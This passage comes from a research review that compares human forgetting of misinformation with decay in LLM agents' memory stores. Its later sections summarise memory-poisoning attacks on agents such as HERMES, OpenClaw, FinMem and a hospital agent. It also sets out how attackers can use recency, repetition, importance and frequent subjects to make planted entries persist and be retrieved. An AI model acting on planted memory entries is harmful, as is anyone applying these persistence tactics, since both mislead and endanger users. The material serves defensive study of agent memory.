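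Keeping the old value makes such errors reversible and lets the system answer questions about the past. In Wang and colleagues' test, a system that rewrote entries in place answered only 42 percent of historical questions correctly. But the old value can cause confusion again if the program shows it as a separate entry. Spencer found that a system using separate entries answered 72 of 81 questions about past values correctly, while one that mentioned the earlier value inside the current entry answered 79. In the second format, a single note would give Lena's new employer and add that she worked at Brandt until September.

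## Do people forget false information, or only where it came from?

An outdated fact usually has a newer one to replace it, but a planted claim may have no newer entry that contradicts it. A store that fades like human memory would offer some protection if people forgot false information sooner than true information. Experiments since the 1940s have found little evidence that they do. Some false beliefs weaken within days or weeks, about as other memories do. Others hold steady or even gain influence, because people forget why they doubted a claim but still remember it.

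### A false suggestion about a road sign

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students a series of slides in which a car turns at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction, and the rest saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned a sign in passing, and for about half the students it was the wrong sign. After reading an unrelated story for 20 minutes, they were shown two slides and picked the one they had seen before. Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75 percent chose correctly, compared with 41 percent of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

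The misinformation effect occurs when something people learn after an event changes what they report about it. In FORRT's catalogue of replications, the entry for *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory* lists one replication, from 2025, which also found the effect.

The students might have remembered the right sign and gone along with the questionnaire to be helpful. To check this, Loftus and colleagues ran a second experiment with 90 people and afterwards told them that the questionnaire might have mentioned a sign they hadn't seen. Of the 17 people who had been misled and had chosen the wrong slide, only two (12 percent) could now say both which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned.

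A third experiment, with 648 students, varied when they read the false suggestion and when they took the final test. Some read the suggestion right after the slides and others just before the test, which came immediately or after 20 minutes, a day, two days or a week. Excluding students tested immediately, 46 percent of those misled early chose the correct sign, compared with 31.5 percent of those misled late. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a weaker memory is easier to alter.

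But this comparison changes two things at once. When the suggestion comes late, the memory of the sign is older, but the suggestion is also fresher at the test. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to vary the two intervals separately, which would have required nearly three times as many students. Their results for the late suggestion alone are more informative, because there the suggestion was always fresh. Accuracy still fell as more time passed since the slides. Ordinary forgetting can't explain this, since it moves accuracy towards 50 percent, and accuracy was already well below 50 percent and falling. One earlier experiment, by Dooling and Christiaansen, used stories about famous people and found the opposite, with false information doing more damage when it came before the delay. Loftus and colleagues could not explain the difference.

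When a memory has faded, a person can adopt a false suggestion because they have nothing to check it against. Students who read no suggestion were guessing after two days. If nobody in a group remembers the sign and nobody reads a suggestion, half of them will guess correctly. If 37 percent instead adopt a false suggestion and the rest guess, 31.5 percent will be right. In this example, the suggestion lowers accuracy without erasing anyone's memory of the sign.

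In other cases the true memory may survive, but people recall the newer one instead. Loftus and colleagues could not tell whether the suggestion had altered the original memory or was competing with it. They showed that many people had noticed the sign. When 90 others filled in a diagram of the scene right after the slides, 45 percent drew or named the correct sign.

The same experiment also shows a false memory fading. Students misled right after seeing the slides scored far below chance if tested immediately, but close to chance if tested a week later. By then they no longer favored the false sign, but they had not regained their memory of the true one, so they ended up guessing.

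Other studies disagree about how long false suggestions last. *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details* tested 46 people on pictures they had seen, either immediately or after a delay. In the immediate test, people accepted 53 percent of the false details that had been suggested to them and 13 percent of those that had not. After the delay, the figures were 33 and 28 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap narrowed because people accepted fewer of the suggested details and more of the others.

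Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, found a more durable effect. They interviewed soldiers two months after a deployment to Afghanistan and mentioned an event that had never happened. The soldiers said they had not experienced it. Seven months later, 26 percent reported on a questionnaire that they had. These soldiers may have remembered the event but forgotten that they had heard of it in the interview.

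### Remembering a fact without its source

Source memory is memory for where, when or how one learned something, rather than for what one learned. The leading theory is the source monitoring framework, set out by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay in 1993. In this theory, memories carry no label that names their source. People work out the source from what else they remember, such as sights and sounds, the time and place, how they felt, and whether they had to think hard to produce the idea. If these details don't identify the source, people rely on how familiar the memory feels or how easily it comes to mind.

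The theory predicts that similar sources are easy to confuse. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each solution. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they were most accurate about the source of an idea if they had done both steps alone. By comparison, the odds of a correct answer were 86 percent lower if the chatbot had helped with the sentence only, and 95 percent lower if it had helped with the idea only. Someone who would otherwise be right 90 percent of the time would be right 56 percent of the time in the first case and 31 percent in the second. People also overestimated how well they had done.

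Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory only once, so their results don't show how fast it fades. Other evidence on this is mixed. *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people saw a colour word and a patch of colour and easily judged whether the two matched. But when they were unexpectedly asked for the patch's colour, they picked the colour the word had named as often as the correct one. They remembered the two colours, but within seconds they couldn't say which had been the word and which the patch. They may never have stored that detail, in which case the result doesn't show fading.

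*Does sleep benefit source memory?* compared people who had slept during a 12-hour interval with people who had stayed awake. Source memory was slightly better after sleep, at 0.61 against 0.57 on a standard score, while memory for the items themselves did not differ significantly. These results do not establish that source memory is more fragile, although it might be, because an effect can be significant on one measure and not on the other without the two effects differing significantly.

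There is also evidence that people tend to forget content and context together. In *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience of forgetting*, people recalled fewer items after a long delay than after a short one, but they remembered the context of the items they did recall about equally well after either delay.

Comparing how quickly people forget facts and their sources is difficult. Questions about sources are usually harder, as *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes, so source memory often starts from a lower level. Whether it then fades faster can depend on whether one counts the number of items lost or the proportion lost. People clearly can remember a fact and forget its source, but it is much less certain that they normally forget the source first.

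### When a discredited message gains influence

If people forget why they distrusted a message but remember its arguments, the message should become more persuasive with time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield reported it in 1949 after finding that an army propaganda film had changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

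Hovland and Weiss followed this up in 1951 with printed messages on four topics, including atomic submarines and antihistamines. They told some readers that a message came from a trustworthy source and others that it came from an untrustworthy one. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) summarises the findings of this and similar experiments. Trusted sources were more persuasive at first, but their influence later declined, while that of distrusted sources stayed the same or rose slightly. Readers could still name the untrustworthy sources when asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded that readers remembered the source but had stopped connecting it with the message.

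The changes in that experiment were small. Kumkale and Albarracín express them as d, the change in agreement divided by the standard deviation. For the distrusted sources, d was 0.13, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.32 on the four topics, and all four 95 percent confidence intervals included zero.

Kumkale and Albarracín then combined 72 data sets on 2,480 people who had received a message together with a reason to doubt it. The first delayed test came an average of 18 days after the message. Agreement had risen by 0.08 by then, but it had risen by the same amount among people who had never seen the message, so on average the discredited messages did not gain influence. Among people who had received the message from a trusted source, agreement fell by 0.21, which narrowed the gap between trusted and discredited messages.

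A real increase did occur under narrower conditions. The reason for doubt had to come after the message, and readers had to be willing and able to think about the arguments. The table gives the change in agreement over time, as d:

| Readers and message | Reason for doubt came first | Reason for doubt came last |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown repeatedly | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Message shown once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
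| Topic matters to the reader | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Topic matters little | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Reader knows a lot about the topic | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Reader knows little or a moderate amount | −0.06 | 0.05 |

The order probably matters because a reader who has been warned can discount each argument while reading it. A reader warned afterwards has already absorbed the arguments, and the warning is a separate memory that can lose its connection to them. Pratkanis and colleagues, who ran 17 experiments on the effect in the 1980s, proposed that the warning and the message act like two opposing messages, and that the one presented last loses its force sooner.

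The limited data on memory support this. In the 11 data sets that recorded how many people still remembered the reason for doubt, the sleeper effect was weaker when more people remembered it. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, reminding people of the source just before the final test turned a small increase in agreement (0.11) into a decrease (−0.21), though both estimates are imprecise.

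The length of the delay made no difference, which is surprising for an effect that is supposed to depend on forgetting. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that longer delays weaken memory of the arguments as much as memory of the source, and people's recall of the messages did drop considerably over time.

Researchers have long doubted whether the sleeper effect is real. In a 1973 review, Capon and Hulbert found the effect so unreliable that they recommended giving up on it. The typical experiment had only 27 people in the group that received a reason for doubt, too few to detect an effect of d = 0.2. Kumkale and Albarracín attribute the earlier failures to many experiments lacking the right conditions.

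That explanation is plausible, but it relies mostly on comparisons between experiments that also differed in other ways. The conditions also overlap, since studies that repeated the message tended to use topics that readers knew well. They also found that the increase was largest where the message had persuaded people least at first. They concede that this may be partly a statistical necessity, because a group that happens to score low on the first test has more room to rise on the second. Even under the best conditions, the average increase was only 0.25. The sleeper effect therefore looks small and limited to particular circumstances, and it would be wrong to assume that discredited claims generally grow stronger with time.

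### Using a claim after its retraction

A false claim sometimes continues to influence people even though they remember that it was withdrawn, which is called the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Johnson and Seifert had people read a report about a fictional warehouse fire. The report first blamed carelessly stored flammable materials and later retracted this. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* recounts that readers acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the retracted claim when they answered questions about the fire. For instance, a reader might mention the materials when asked what could have caused the explosions.

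The standard experiment compares people who read a false claim and its correction, people who read only the claim, and people who never read the claim. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction typically reduces reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of the group that never read it. *Vaccination against misinformation*, however, describes the reduction as slight and, in some studies, absent.

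There are two main explanations for why people keep using a claim after it has been corrected. In the first, the claim and the correction compete in memory, and a person who retrieves only the claim will use it. In the second, readers build a mental model of what happened, and a retraction removes the cause of an event, such as a fire, without supplying another. They keep using the old cause because the story makes no sense without one.

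*The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) develops the second explanation in a way that would also account for why order matters in the sleeper effect. Readers who know from the start that an informant is unreliable build that knowledge into their mental model of the event, while readers who learn it later keep it as a separate memory whose link to the event weakens. The researchers waited 45 minutes before their test to give this link time to fade.

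The effect does not appear everywhere. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) tested whether a retracted accusation still harms people's impression of the accused. Before the retraction, the accusation did a lot of damage. Afterward, one experiment found a small lingering effect, two found none, and a meta-analysis of all three was inconclusive. This suggests that retractions work better for some kinds of claim than for others, though it doesn't overturn the results on causes of events such as the fire.

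People can keep relying on false information after it has been corrected, even without a long delay, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. *STALE* found a similar problem in language models, which can recognise a change without acting on it.

### Repetition and belief

Psychologists call the tendency to believe a claim more after it is repeated the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If so, the effect should shrink as familiarity fades. But if people forget that they saw the statement in an experiment and come to think they learned it somewhere more reliable, the effect should grow over time, as in the sleeper effect.

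Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested these predictions on 567 British adults. Each read 64 trivia statements, half of them true and half false, and sorted them by topic. They then rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) on four occasions over a month. Each time, they rated 16 of the original statements and 16 new ones, and they never rated the same statement twice.

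| Time since reading | Average rating, repeated | Average rating, new | Difference | People who rated repeated statements higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

After a month, about a fifth of the original difference remained. This is good evidence that unfounded beliefs can fade, because Henderson and colleagues planned the analysis in advance and followed the same people throughout. The result also contradicts the idea that repeated claims gain credibility as people forget their source.

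No single stability S fits this decline, as with Ebbinghaus's results. S would have to be about 2 days for the first day, 16 days for the rest of the first week and 35 days for the rest of the month.

However, these were trivia statements chosen because people had no idea whether they were true. A belief that matters to someone may last longer. The main analysis also didn't separate true statements from false ones, so it measured how repetition's influence fades for both kinds together.

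Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (g is almost the same as d) after correcting for a bias in the results of small studies. The effect was 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 with a delay on the same day, 0.36 with a delay of up to a week and 0.25 with a longer one, but there was no steady trend once they allowed for other differences between the studies. Henderson and colleagues' result is the better guide to the effect of time, because they varied the delay while keeping the people and the procedure the same.

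Telling people whether a claim was true during the first reading made a large difference. Without that information, the effect of repetition on truth ratings was 0.43. When people were told that a statement was false, the effect was −0.18, meaning they rated the repeated statement as less true than a new one. In an exploratory analysis, cues that the source was unreliable reversed the effect more strongly (−0.73), while labels such as "disputed" or "false" did nothing on average (0.04). These last two figures are uncertain because few studies tested each type of cue.

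Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often they had appeared. Henderson and colleagues' participants read each statement only once before rating it, so a rumour that someone hears every week may not fade the way their trivia did.

### If agents forget as people do

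The research on people suggests three further predictions for agents, which are again inferences.

An entry will not fade faster just because it is false. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, repetition increased belief in both false statements (0.33) and true ones (0.46), and the difference was not significant. People resist a false claim when they have been warned or clearly remember something that contradicts it. Since the agents' retention formulas don't factor in truth, a planted entry should fade at the same rate as a true one with the same age, layer and history of use. Storing matched pairs of true and false entries and comparing how long each remains retrievable would test this. When a planted entry fades, the agent won't necessarily recover the truth. If the true entry has also faded, or the false one overwrote it, the agent will have neither, like the students who had forgotten both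 signs.

A warning stored apart from a false claim can disappear before the claim does. Suppose an annual report contains a false profit figure and a news item later exposes it. FinMem would file the report in its deep layer and the news item in its shallow one. If the agent used neither, FinMem's published formulas would delete the correction within 26 days but keep the false figure for at least 172 days. Similarly, *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on fake news help human readers only briefly.

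Repetition and retrieval will preserve false entries. An agent may do worse than a person here, because the extra belief people gain from a repetition fades over the following weeks, while the stability a MemoryBank entry gains from each recall is permanent. With time measured in days, an entry recalled 27 times would still have 34 percent of its weight after a month without use.

Unlike a person, an agent can be built so that it never loses the source of a claim before the claim itself. People have to reconstruct where a memory came from, using clues that fade. A program can store the source in the same record as the claim, exempt it from decay and print it every time it retrieves the claim. This works only if the program records the source when it saves the claim and copies it whenever it rewrites or summarises the entry. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables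 Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save claims from outside sources without recording their origin and later present them as their own knowledge.

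## Do planted memories fade before they do harm?

Decay can protect an agent from a planted entry only if the entry loses its weight before a request retrieves it. Attack studies usually test the agent right after planting an entry, so they show how well new entries work but provide little evidence of how their effect changes over time.

### A forgetting test with an unspecified rule

The most direct test so far comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*. Their attack plants one false entry that affects the agent only when a later request contains a particular phrase. After planting it, they ran 10 to 40 rounds of ordinary dialogue while the memory system applied one of three operations. Consolidation merges and summarises entries, updating revises old entries when related ones arrive, and forgetting drops some entries. They then measured the attack success rate on requests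 with the phrase and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions. All figures are percentages:

| Rounds | Consolidation: attack success | Accuracy | Updating: attack success | Accuracy | Forgetting: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 93 | 96 | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| 20 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 30 | 94 | 86 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 89 |
| 40 | 92 | 81 | 95 | 92 | 90 | 86 |

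Between 10 and 40 rounds, forgetting lowered attack success by 5 points and ordinary accuracy by 8. The other two operations also lowered ordinary accuracy more than attack success. Wang and colleagues attribute the large loss under consolidation to summaries that blurred related details or added unsupported ones.

Wang and colleagues don't specify how the forgetting operation worked. They take its name from a survey's list of memory operations and give no formula, rate or threshold. They attribute the attack's survival to an attacker's ability to present a planted entry as important, which suggests that importance affected what was forgotten. They don't report how many planted entries the operation removed. They also measured time in rounds of dialogue, not days. Forty rounds could fit into an afternoon, and a rule with a stability of several weeks would barely have lowered any weights in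 that time.

The test also lacked a control in which the dialogue continued without any of the three operations. The updating runs are a rough substitute. Attack success stayed at 95 percent or above in those runs, so the extra dialogue alone probably didn't weaken the attack, and forgetting may account for the 5-point drop. But the drop could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points if each figure comes from the 100 test questions Wang and colleagues set aside for each agent.

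The planted entry lasted partly because almost no other entry matched the requests as closely. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of genuine entries from 1,000 to 7,000, it still ranked first for more than 95 percent of the requests that contained the phrase. New entries replace an old one in the prompt only if they match the request about as well, and few entries on other subjects do. A close match also helps an old entry in stores that add relevance and recency scores, but much less in stores that multiply them.

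### When the model decides what to store

How text was processed before storage made a much larger difference than forgetting did. An older attack called AgentPoison succeeded on 72 percent of requests to a personal assistant that stored text as it arrived, but on 2 percent when Mem0 first extracted facts from the text and rewrote them. Wang and colleagues designed the attack in *MemPoison* to survive this step, and it succeeded on 95 percent of requests.

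They also attacked HERMES, where the model that answers the user also decides what to save. They presented a false medical recommendation as a user's personal preference, then asked medical questions in a new session. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

| Model running HERMES | Entry stored, percent | Attack succeeded, percent | Success among stored entries, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
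| Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 84 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 71 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 12 | 60 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse in another test, where a separate memory system wrote the entries and Claude only answered from them. The planted entry reached the store in 92 percent of attempts, and the attack succeeded 88 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training helps a model more when it decides what to save than when it uses what is already stored. The two tests also differed in subject and memory system, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

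*Hidden in Memory* found a similar contrast. When the model controlled the memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 percent of planted entries meant to change an agent's actions, while five other models saved between 67 and 97 percent. But when such an entry was already in the store and a related request retrieved it, Claude acted on it 60 percent of the time, compared with 79 to 89 percent for the others. Claude also saved 64 percent of false statements about the user's preferences and beliefs.

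This protection does not depend on decay, because the rejected entries never reach the store. HERMES loads its memory without ranking it, so once it had saved an entry, only deleting the entry or changing its text could have made a difference.

### A prediction of self-healing memory

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* explicitly predicts that decay will protect an agent. Its defence, built for an agent that searches hospital records, gives every candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on whether the agent's code looks safe and fits the question, and whether the answer matches the known correct one. The defence stores only high-scoring entries. When it later searches them, it reduces each score according to the entry's age and ignores any that fall below a threshold.

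The researchers predicted that old planted entries would lose trust, so that attacks would succeed less often as ordinary queries continued. They called this "self-healing". They tested the defence with 101 attack queries on each of two models, both now outdated:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Entries stored | 0 | 82 |
| Malicious entries among those stored | 0 | 54 |
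| Trust scores of stored entries | none | all 1.0 |
| Stored entries removed by a simulated filter at 0.5 | none to remove | 0 |

Neither run tested the prediction. With GPT-4o-mini, the program rejected every candidate, including harmless ones, so the memory held nothing that could decay. With Gemini, the memory held many malicious entries, but the researchers don't describe a waiting period before they simulated the filter. They also didn't measure whether attacks became less successful over later queries.

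A longer test would probably have removed the harmless entries along with the malicious ones. Suppose that trust decays exponentially and halves every 30 days (the paper's main text gives no rate). An entry that starts at 1.0 would then reach the threshold of 0.5 after 30 days, whether it is malicious or harmless. All 82 entries had the same score and were probably about the same age, so the filter would have dropped the 54 malicious and 28 harmless entries at about the same time. A true entry that started at 0.7 would have been dropped after about 15 days. If the model gives a false entry a higher starting score than a true one, this kind of decay keeps the false entry longer.

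### How long a planted note lasts in FinMem

FinMem's formulas allow a more exact calculation of how long a planted memory lasts. Suppose an attacker gets a false news item into the documents that the trading agent reads. The program stores the item in the shallow layer, most likely with 40 importance points. If the agent never names the item as influential, its importance falls below 5 after 20 days and the program deletes it.

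Now suppose the agent names the note as pivotal on the day it arrives, which adds 5 points. Yu and colleagues don't give the threshold for promotion, so this example assumes that 45 points are enough and that the note keeps them when it moves to the intermediate layer. If the agent never uses it again, it lasts for

ln(45/5) / −ln(0.967) ≈ 65 days

One favourable judgement would therefore more than triple the note's life. If the note later reached the deep layer, again with an importance of 45 points, it would last another 182 days there. The assumed importance has only a moderate effect, since halving it to 22.5 points would shorten the two periods by 21 and 57 days.

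Even the unused note may last long enough to do harm. FinMem makes a decision every trading day, so the note is available for about 14 decisions before the program deletes it. A day after it arrives, its recency is still 0.93. A false takeover rumour would probably do most of its harm in the first few days, when the formula has barely reduced its weight. These lifetimes follow from the published formulas, and nobody has measured them with planted notes.

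### What an outsider can influence

Even without access to the memory store, an attacker can affect how long an entry lasts. Retention rules depend on an entry's dates, importance, use and type, and outsiders can influence all four.

The date is the simplest case, because a newly planted entry has a recent one. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five memory designs in a simulated office assistant, including MemoryOS, which has short-, medium- and long-term layers. Each assistant processed five days of ordinary work before receiving a malicious email or calendar invitation. The designs saved about 98 percent of the planted entries. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform what they save, missed any, so the layers in MemoryOS didn't keep any out. Across all designs, the agents acted on a planted entry in about 60 percent of cases. Since the planted entry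 arrived after the week's other messages, a preference for recent entries would have favoured it.

Attackers can also influence how important a memory appears. Dash and colleagues found that when an agent summarises a long conversation, it treats repetition as a sign of importance. Attacks that relied on this got their content into HERMES's memory in 85 percent of attempts and into OpenClaw's in 45 percent. Of the stored entries, 70 percent on HERMES and 11 percent on OpenClaw influenced a later session. If memories decay according to their importance, the same repetition could also make planted entries fade more slowly, although Dash and colleagues didn't test this.

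An outsider can make the agent use a planted entry more often by choosing a subject the user often asks about. Procedures are a special case because HERMES can save the steps of a finished task and improve them each time it repeats the task. Dash and colleagues point out that the agent treats every step that ran without an error as validated, even a harmful one, and builds later versions around it. They describe this as a risk but didn't measure how it develops. In their tests, 58 percent of attempts to plant a harmful procedure succeeded, and 62 percent of the stored procedures influenced a later session.

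How much an outsider can influence the assigned type depends on the design. FinMem sorts notes by document, and altering a company's annual report is much harder than spreading a rumour. But in stores where a model assigns the type from the content, a false statement about who the user is may end up in a category that fades slowly. In NMAFC, the two-tier memory that Edogun and colleagues tested, such a statement could become a core anchor and never fade.

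### Dormant entries and related requests

A planted entry can stay in the store without effect until someone asks about its subject. *Hidden in Memory* measured this with six models from 2026 and 400 planted aims. Half concerned how the assistant talks to the user, for instance by recommending a certain brand, and half concerned actions such as handling files. The researchers started a new session, without the document that had carried the attack, and made requests that were either related or unrelated to the planted entry. The ranges show the lowest and highest of the six models, in percent:

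| Aim of the planted entry | Later request | Entry retrieved | Used once retrieved | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the conversation | Related | 90–95 | 42–85 | 41–74 |
| Change the conversation | Unrelated | 3–8 | 0–6 | 0–1 |
| Change an action | Related | 94–98 | 60–89 | 3–66 |
| Change an action | Unrelated | 13–18 | 6–17 | 0–5 |

The last column also counts attempts in which the entry never reached the store, which explains the 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The subject of the request mattered far more than the choice of model. Related requests retrieved the planted entry at least 90 percent of the time, and unrelated ones at most 18 percent.

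In these tests, a "dormant" entry is one that nobody had used yet, even if it was recent. The main experiments started a new session between planting and use but did not simulate weeks passing, so their results apply when a related request arrives while the entry still has its full weight.

Decay should weaken a planted entry that lies dormant for a long time, but even the low rate at which unrelated requests retrieve it could keep it fresh. In MemoryBank and the simulated town, every retrieval restarts the decay, even if the model ignores the entry. Suppose each unrelated request has a 5 percent chance of retrieving the planted entry, and the user makes 20 such requests a day. If the requests are independent, the entry has a 64 percent chance of being retrieved at least once on any given day. It could therefore stay fresh for months without affecting any answer. The retrieval rate would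 probably be lower in a large store, where more entries compete for each place in the prompt.

### From one session into long-term memory

The text of the current session is in effect an agent's fastest-fading memory layer, because a reset erases all of it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether false information can move from the session into long-term memory. They used OpenClaw, an agent that periodically checks sources such as email and news feeds. In the January 2026 version they tested, these background checks shared a session with the user's conversation, so whatever the agent read could affect its later answers.

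Zhang and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and added posts with false claims about software, investments and academic papers. One post recommended a software version with a known security flaw. The posts contained no hidden commands. Five agents with different personalities, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during background checks.

When asked a related question in the same session, the boldest agent was misled in 61 percent of cases and the most sceptical in 17 percent. These figures are for posts written by a moderator, where all the comments agreed with the post. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and an attacker with several accounts can easily produce such agreement.

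To test long-term memory, they gave the agent unrelated tasks and then asked it, more or less firmly, to save what it had learned. They never asked it to save the false claim in particular. After a reset, they put a related question to the agent in a new session. In one version the agent had gone straight to the false post, and in the other it had browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was false. All figures are percentages, without web search:

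| Request to save | Direct: claim saved | Direct: agent misled later | One in 20: claim saved | One in 20: agent misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 27 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Polite request | 40 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| Direct instruction | 64 | 42 | 13 | 7 |
| Request to review the whole session | 91 | 76 | 29 | 18 |

The first row shows most clearly how forgetting can protect an agent from false information. Without a request to save, the reset removed the false claims every time, and none of them affected the next session. The reset also removed everything useful that the agent hadn't saved.

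A single sentence from the user was enough to undo this protection. The agent chose what was worth keeping, and its choices kept some false claims in memory much longer, as promotion does in FinMem. Mixing the false post with 19 harmless ones reduced the problem considerably but didn't remove it. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per cell (five agents and nine claims), so the dip from 18 to 13 percent in the fourth column is only two runs.

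OpenClaw also forgets by trimming old material from long sessions. Some false claims survived this too, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that trimming saves space but is not a reliable defence. Letting agents search the web when they answered the final question helped more. After the firmest request to save, this access lowered the share of misled agents from 76 to 42 percent in the direct version and from 18 to 11 percent in the other.

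These results come from one model and an old version of OpenClaw. A change proposed in February 2026 removes some background activity from the session's record, but background checks and conversation still share a session. Zhang and colleagues also didn't wait long before testing the new session, so their study shows how false claims reach long-term memory but not how long they last there.

### When decay should help

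Whether decay works in time depends on how long an unused entry lasts and how often related requests arrive. If these requests come at random, on average once every m days, and the program deletes an unused entry after L days, the chance that at least one arrives in time to retrieve it is

P = 1 − e^(−L/m)

This assumes that a related request always retrieves the entry until the program deletes it. The table gives P for four lifetimes. Three come from the FinMem examples, and 28 days is GitHub's limit for unused entries in Copilot's memory:

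| Lifetime if unused | Related request once a week | Once a month | Twice a year | Once a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 94% | 49% | 10% | 5% |
| 28 days | 98% | 61% | 14% | 7% |
| 65 days | over 99% | 89% | 30% | 16% |
| 182 days | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 39% |

Decay should therefore help against false entries on subjects that rarely come up. Suppose Lena's assistant summarises a web page for her and saves a false claim about a museum in a city she never asks about again. Nothing retrieves the claim, so it fades or disappears before it can mislead her. But if she files expenses every month, a false claim about her employer's expense rules with a lifetime of 28 days has a 61 percent chance of coming up before the program deletes it. In a store with reinforcement, that first retrieval also extends the claim's lifetime.

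Fading also protects the user only if the attacker plants the false claim once. If the claim stays on a page the assistant visits regularly, the assistant may save it again after each visit with a new date, so deleting the old copy achieves little. An attacker who targets a particular user can also choose a subject the user often asks about, or plant the entry shortly before it matters.

These are estimates from a simple model, and none of the attack studies has measured them. An experiment to test them would plant the same entries in two stores, one with a known decay rule and one without, and vary the delay before the first related request. It would also need true entries, because a true fact that Lena needs once a year has the same 7 percent chance of still being stored under a 28-day limit.

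## Does forgetting also remove the memories that protect the agent?

A rule that deletes unused entries removes true ones along with false ones, which could make the remaining false ones more harmful. Suppose Lena's assistant holds four genuine entries about her employer's expense rules and retrieves three entries per question. A planted entry on the same subject has to outrank at least two of the genuine ones to reach the prompt, and even then the model sees two entries that contradict it. If Lena files no expenses for a month and the store deletes entries after 28 days without use, all four genuine entries disappear. A false entry planted the following week then has no genuine entries to outrank, and the model sees none that contradict it.

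Ranking by age can have a similar effect without deleting anything. With a stability of 30 days, a genuine entry last used 60 days ago keeps 14 percent of its weight, while a planted entry from five days ago keeps 85 percent. If the store multiplies weight by similarity, the planted entry ranks higher even when it is only a fifth as similar to the question as the genuine one.

### Six genuine entries in a hospital agent's memory

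The most direct evidence that genuine entries protect an agent comes from *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. The attack, an earlier method called MINJA, uses ordinary messages to make a hospital agent look up the wrong patient, and all staff share the agent's memory. The researchers ran it on an empty store and on one with six genuine entries, two about the same patient and four on other medical questions. They also varied the number of attack messages and the number of entries the agent retrieved. The last three columns are percentages:

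| Genuine entries at the start | Attack messages | Entries retrieved, at most | GPT-4o-mini: planted entry retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 62 | 52.94 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 26.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 13.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 38 | 27.27 |

The genuine entries seem to have protected GPT-4o-mini in two ways. They took up places in the prompt, so the planted entries got in about a quarter of the time instead of always. They also reduced the harm when a planted entry got in. Attack success divided by the retrieval rate was 62 percent for the empty store and between 23 and 40 percent for the others. With ten entries retrieved, the prompt had room for all six genuine entries and all four planted ones, but the attack still succeeded less often than with an empty store. The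 Llama agent stored nearly all the planted entries in every condition, so its genuine entries must have helped after storage.

Retrieving more entries made the attack more successful because the genuine entries ranked higher and the extra places went to planted ones. Deletion could have the same effect. If decay leaves only two genuine entries on a subject and the agent retrieves five, the other three places go to the next-ranked entries, which could be planted.

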